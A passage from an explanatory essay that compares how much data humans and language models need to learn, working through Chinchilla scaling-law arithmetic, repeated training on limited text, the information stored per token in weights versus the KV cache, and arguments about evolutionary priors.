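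But most of those bits are redundant. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay about the differences between brains and artificial networks, gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen. Each moment looks almost the same as the last, so very little of the data the eye sends is new. Patel estimates a lower sensory total, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave a large gap.

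Both essays also cite deaf and blind people as evidence. If sensory data made people intelligent, losing most of it should make them much less intelligent. Patel says that deaf and blind people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a weaker claim, that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

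Byrnes extends the argument to people who are deaf and blind from birth. Their case is good evidence that people don't need hundreds of terabytes of sights and sounds. It doesn't show that people could do without experience of the physical world, because a deafblind child still handles objects, moves around and finds out what happens when they push something. A language model trained only on text has none of this experience. The data a deafblind child gets through touch may be small in quantity but unusually informative, because the child chooses what to do next.

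### Would a larger model need less data?

Evolution also gave people a very large network. Larger models generally learn more from each token, and Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses with the roughly 5 trillion weights he attributes to leading models. But he argues that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data than today's. His argument uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a model called Chinchilla:

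L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of a model with N weights after training on D tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms are the extra loss from too few weights and from too little data. The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a model with 1% more weights must therefore train on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best compromise, called compute-optimal, the gain from the extra weights exactly cancels the loss from the missing tokens:

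α A/N^α = β B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, so the avoidable loss is (1 + β/α) B/D^β. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The number of tokens D′ that gives the same loss as before must satisfy

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) B/D^β

which rearranges to

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

So Patel's figure of about ten is right for a compute-optimal model. In his comparison, the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as the model has weights. Giving a compute-optimal model 20 times as many weights would by itself cut the data it needs by a factor of 4.5.

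The exponents are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published fit matched the original data poorly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the general advice on how to divide a budget between weights and data has held up.

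A more serious problem is that Patel relies on the size and data terms adding up independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that this assumption gives systematic errors when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They replace the formula with

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

where k is between 0.31 and 0.45 in their main fits. This turns out not to rescue the larger models. Two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, whatever k is, and the condition for the best compromise is also unchanged. The same derivation therefore applies, and with the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted, unlimited weights would reduce the data by a factor of only 2.6 to 8.6.

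The assumption that the model is compute-optimal matters more. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has a hundredth of the optimal number of weights for its data, the size term accounts for most of its avoidable loss. With the published exponents, unlimited weights would then cut the data needed by a factor of about 300, which is much more than ten but still far less than 75,000.

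All these figures are also long extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person's 200 million words are one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount of data in that range, and nobody has tested the formula on a network with anything like 100 trillion weights.

### Reading the same text again

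The formula also describes models trained on each passage about once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how much more a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, which happens to be about as much language as Patel's adult has encountered.

Repeating the text and enlarging the model lowered the loss at first, then raised it because the models fitted the training text too closely. Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by using a penalty on large weights up to 30 times stronger than usual, and by training several models separately and combining their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited model sizes and numbers of models, they estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to reach the same loss.

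This fivefold gain already includes the benefit of larger models, so it can't simply be multiplied by the 8.5. It shows that the usual training method wastes data, but it is a small part of the gap between models and people.

Perhaps the most important limit, which readers raised in the comments on Patel's essay, is that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token. The formula shows how much data a model needs to reach a given loss, but no person reaches the loss of a leading model, however much they read. Another reader pointed out that a small improvement in loss might greatly improve some ability, including the ability to learn from few examples. So the derivation refutes the idea that larger models will predict text equally well from a human-sized library, but we can't use it to work out how much data a model needs to become as good as a person at algebra.

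### The cost of each added skill

In his second reply, which is about skills, Patel describes a large industry of experts who write examples, mark answers and explain their reasoning so that models can learn particular tasks, even formatting Word documents. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, but in reinforcement learning a model may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

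The reply rightly compares an educated person with an already trained model. But it relies on how much data developers use, which may be much more than a model needs. Patel himself points out that developers can be wasteful because they train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. Kim and colleagues found evidence of such waste when they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Making repeated passes over 4 billion tokens and combining several models gave better results than the usual method did with 73 billion tokens.

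Developers also need this much data only when they want to train the skill into the weights. A model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from a few examples in its context, although it doesn't retain what it learns there the way a person does.

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested a reason why learning in context seems so much more effective than training. He compared how many bits a model stores for each token it reads. The version of Llama 3 in his example has 70 billion weights, each of which takes up 16 bits, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens:

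70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

In use, the model keeps a record called the KV cache, which holds the keys and values that its attention layers computed for every token in the context. Each of its 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

The second figure is 35 million times the first, as Patel said, but it measures storage rather than information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so learning which one came next provides at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. The cache can't contain more information about the text than the text does, because you could delete the cache and rebuild it by running the model over the same tokens. Its 2.6 million bits represent those 17 bits, together with what the weights already contain, in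 a convenient form.

The ratio of 17 bits to 0.075 bits is about 230. Even that is rough, because most tokens are partly predictable and carry fewer than 17 bits, and the weights may not use all their capacity. Still, this smaller ratio supports a weaker version of Patel's point, since a new fact in training, unlike one in the context, competes for space with everything else the model has read.

### Subjects evolution could not have prepared us for

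In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever accepted that evolution may have given people a great deal for seeing, hearing and moving. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough for driving, although a five-year-old has spent most of their life at home and seen little variety. Our ancestors had been using their eyes and limbs for hundreds of millions of years, so a powerful inherited prior is plausible for these abilities.

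But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever therefore thinks that a complicated prior is probably not what makes people good at learning, and that they may just have "better machine learning, period". When Patel questioned him, he agreed that models already do better than the average person at maths and coding, but said that the average person is better at *learning* them.

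The argument works against a prior made of specific knowledge, but much less well against one made of general expectations. Expecting similar things to behave similarly, or complicated things to consist of reusable parts, is useful in algebra as well as in a forest. Mathematics and programming languages also fit the human mind partly because people invented them, choosing notations they could remember and dropping ones they found confusing. And a student who starts programming at 20 has had years of language and schooling, which help make a new subject easy.

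Newer models have also weakened Sutskever's evidence. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on almost every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which, like Python, are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. This suggests that people's advantage in learning a new task no longer holds for all tasks. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra learns efficiently from scratch, because the model was trained on trillions of tokens and may have trained on similar games.

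Even if Sutskever is right about people, evolution would still be a large part of the explanation, since people inherit the brain that does the learning. Patel's guess that evolution found good loss functions and settings for learning fits this reading. The inheritance would then be mostly a learning algorithm and some broad expectations, which a small genome could hold and which would help with subjects our ancestors never encountered. Nobody has yet measured how much data such an inheritance saves. Researchers would have to separate its effect from that of childhood learning, and even the test with the fully disguised game couldn't do this because its players were adults.
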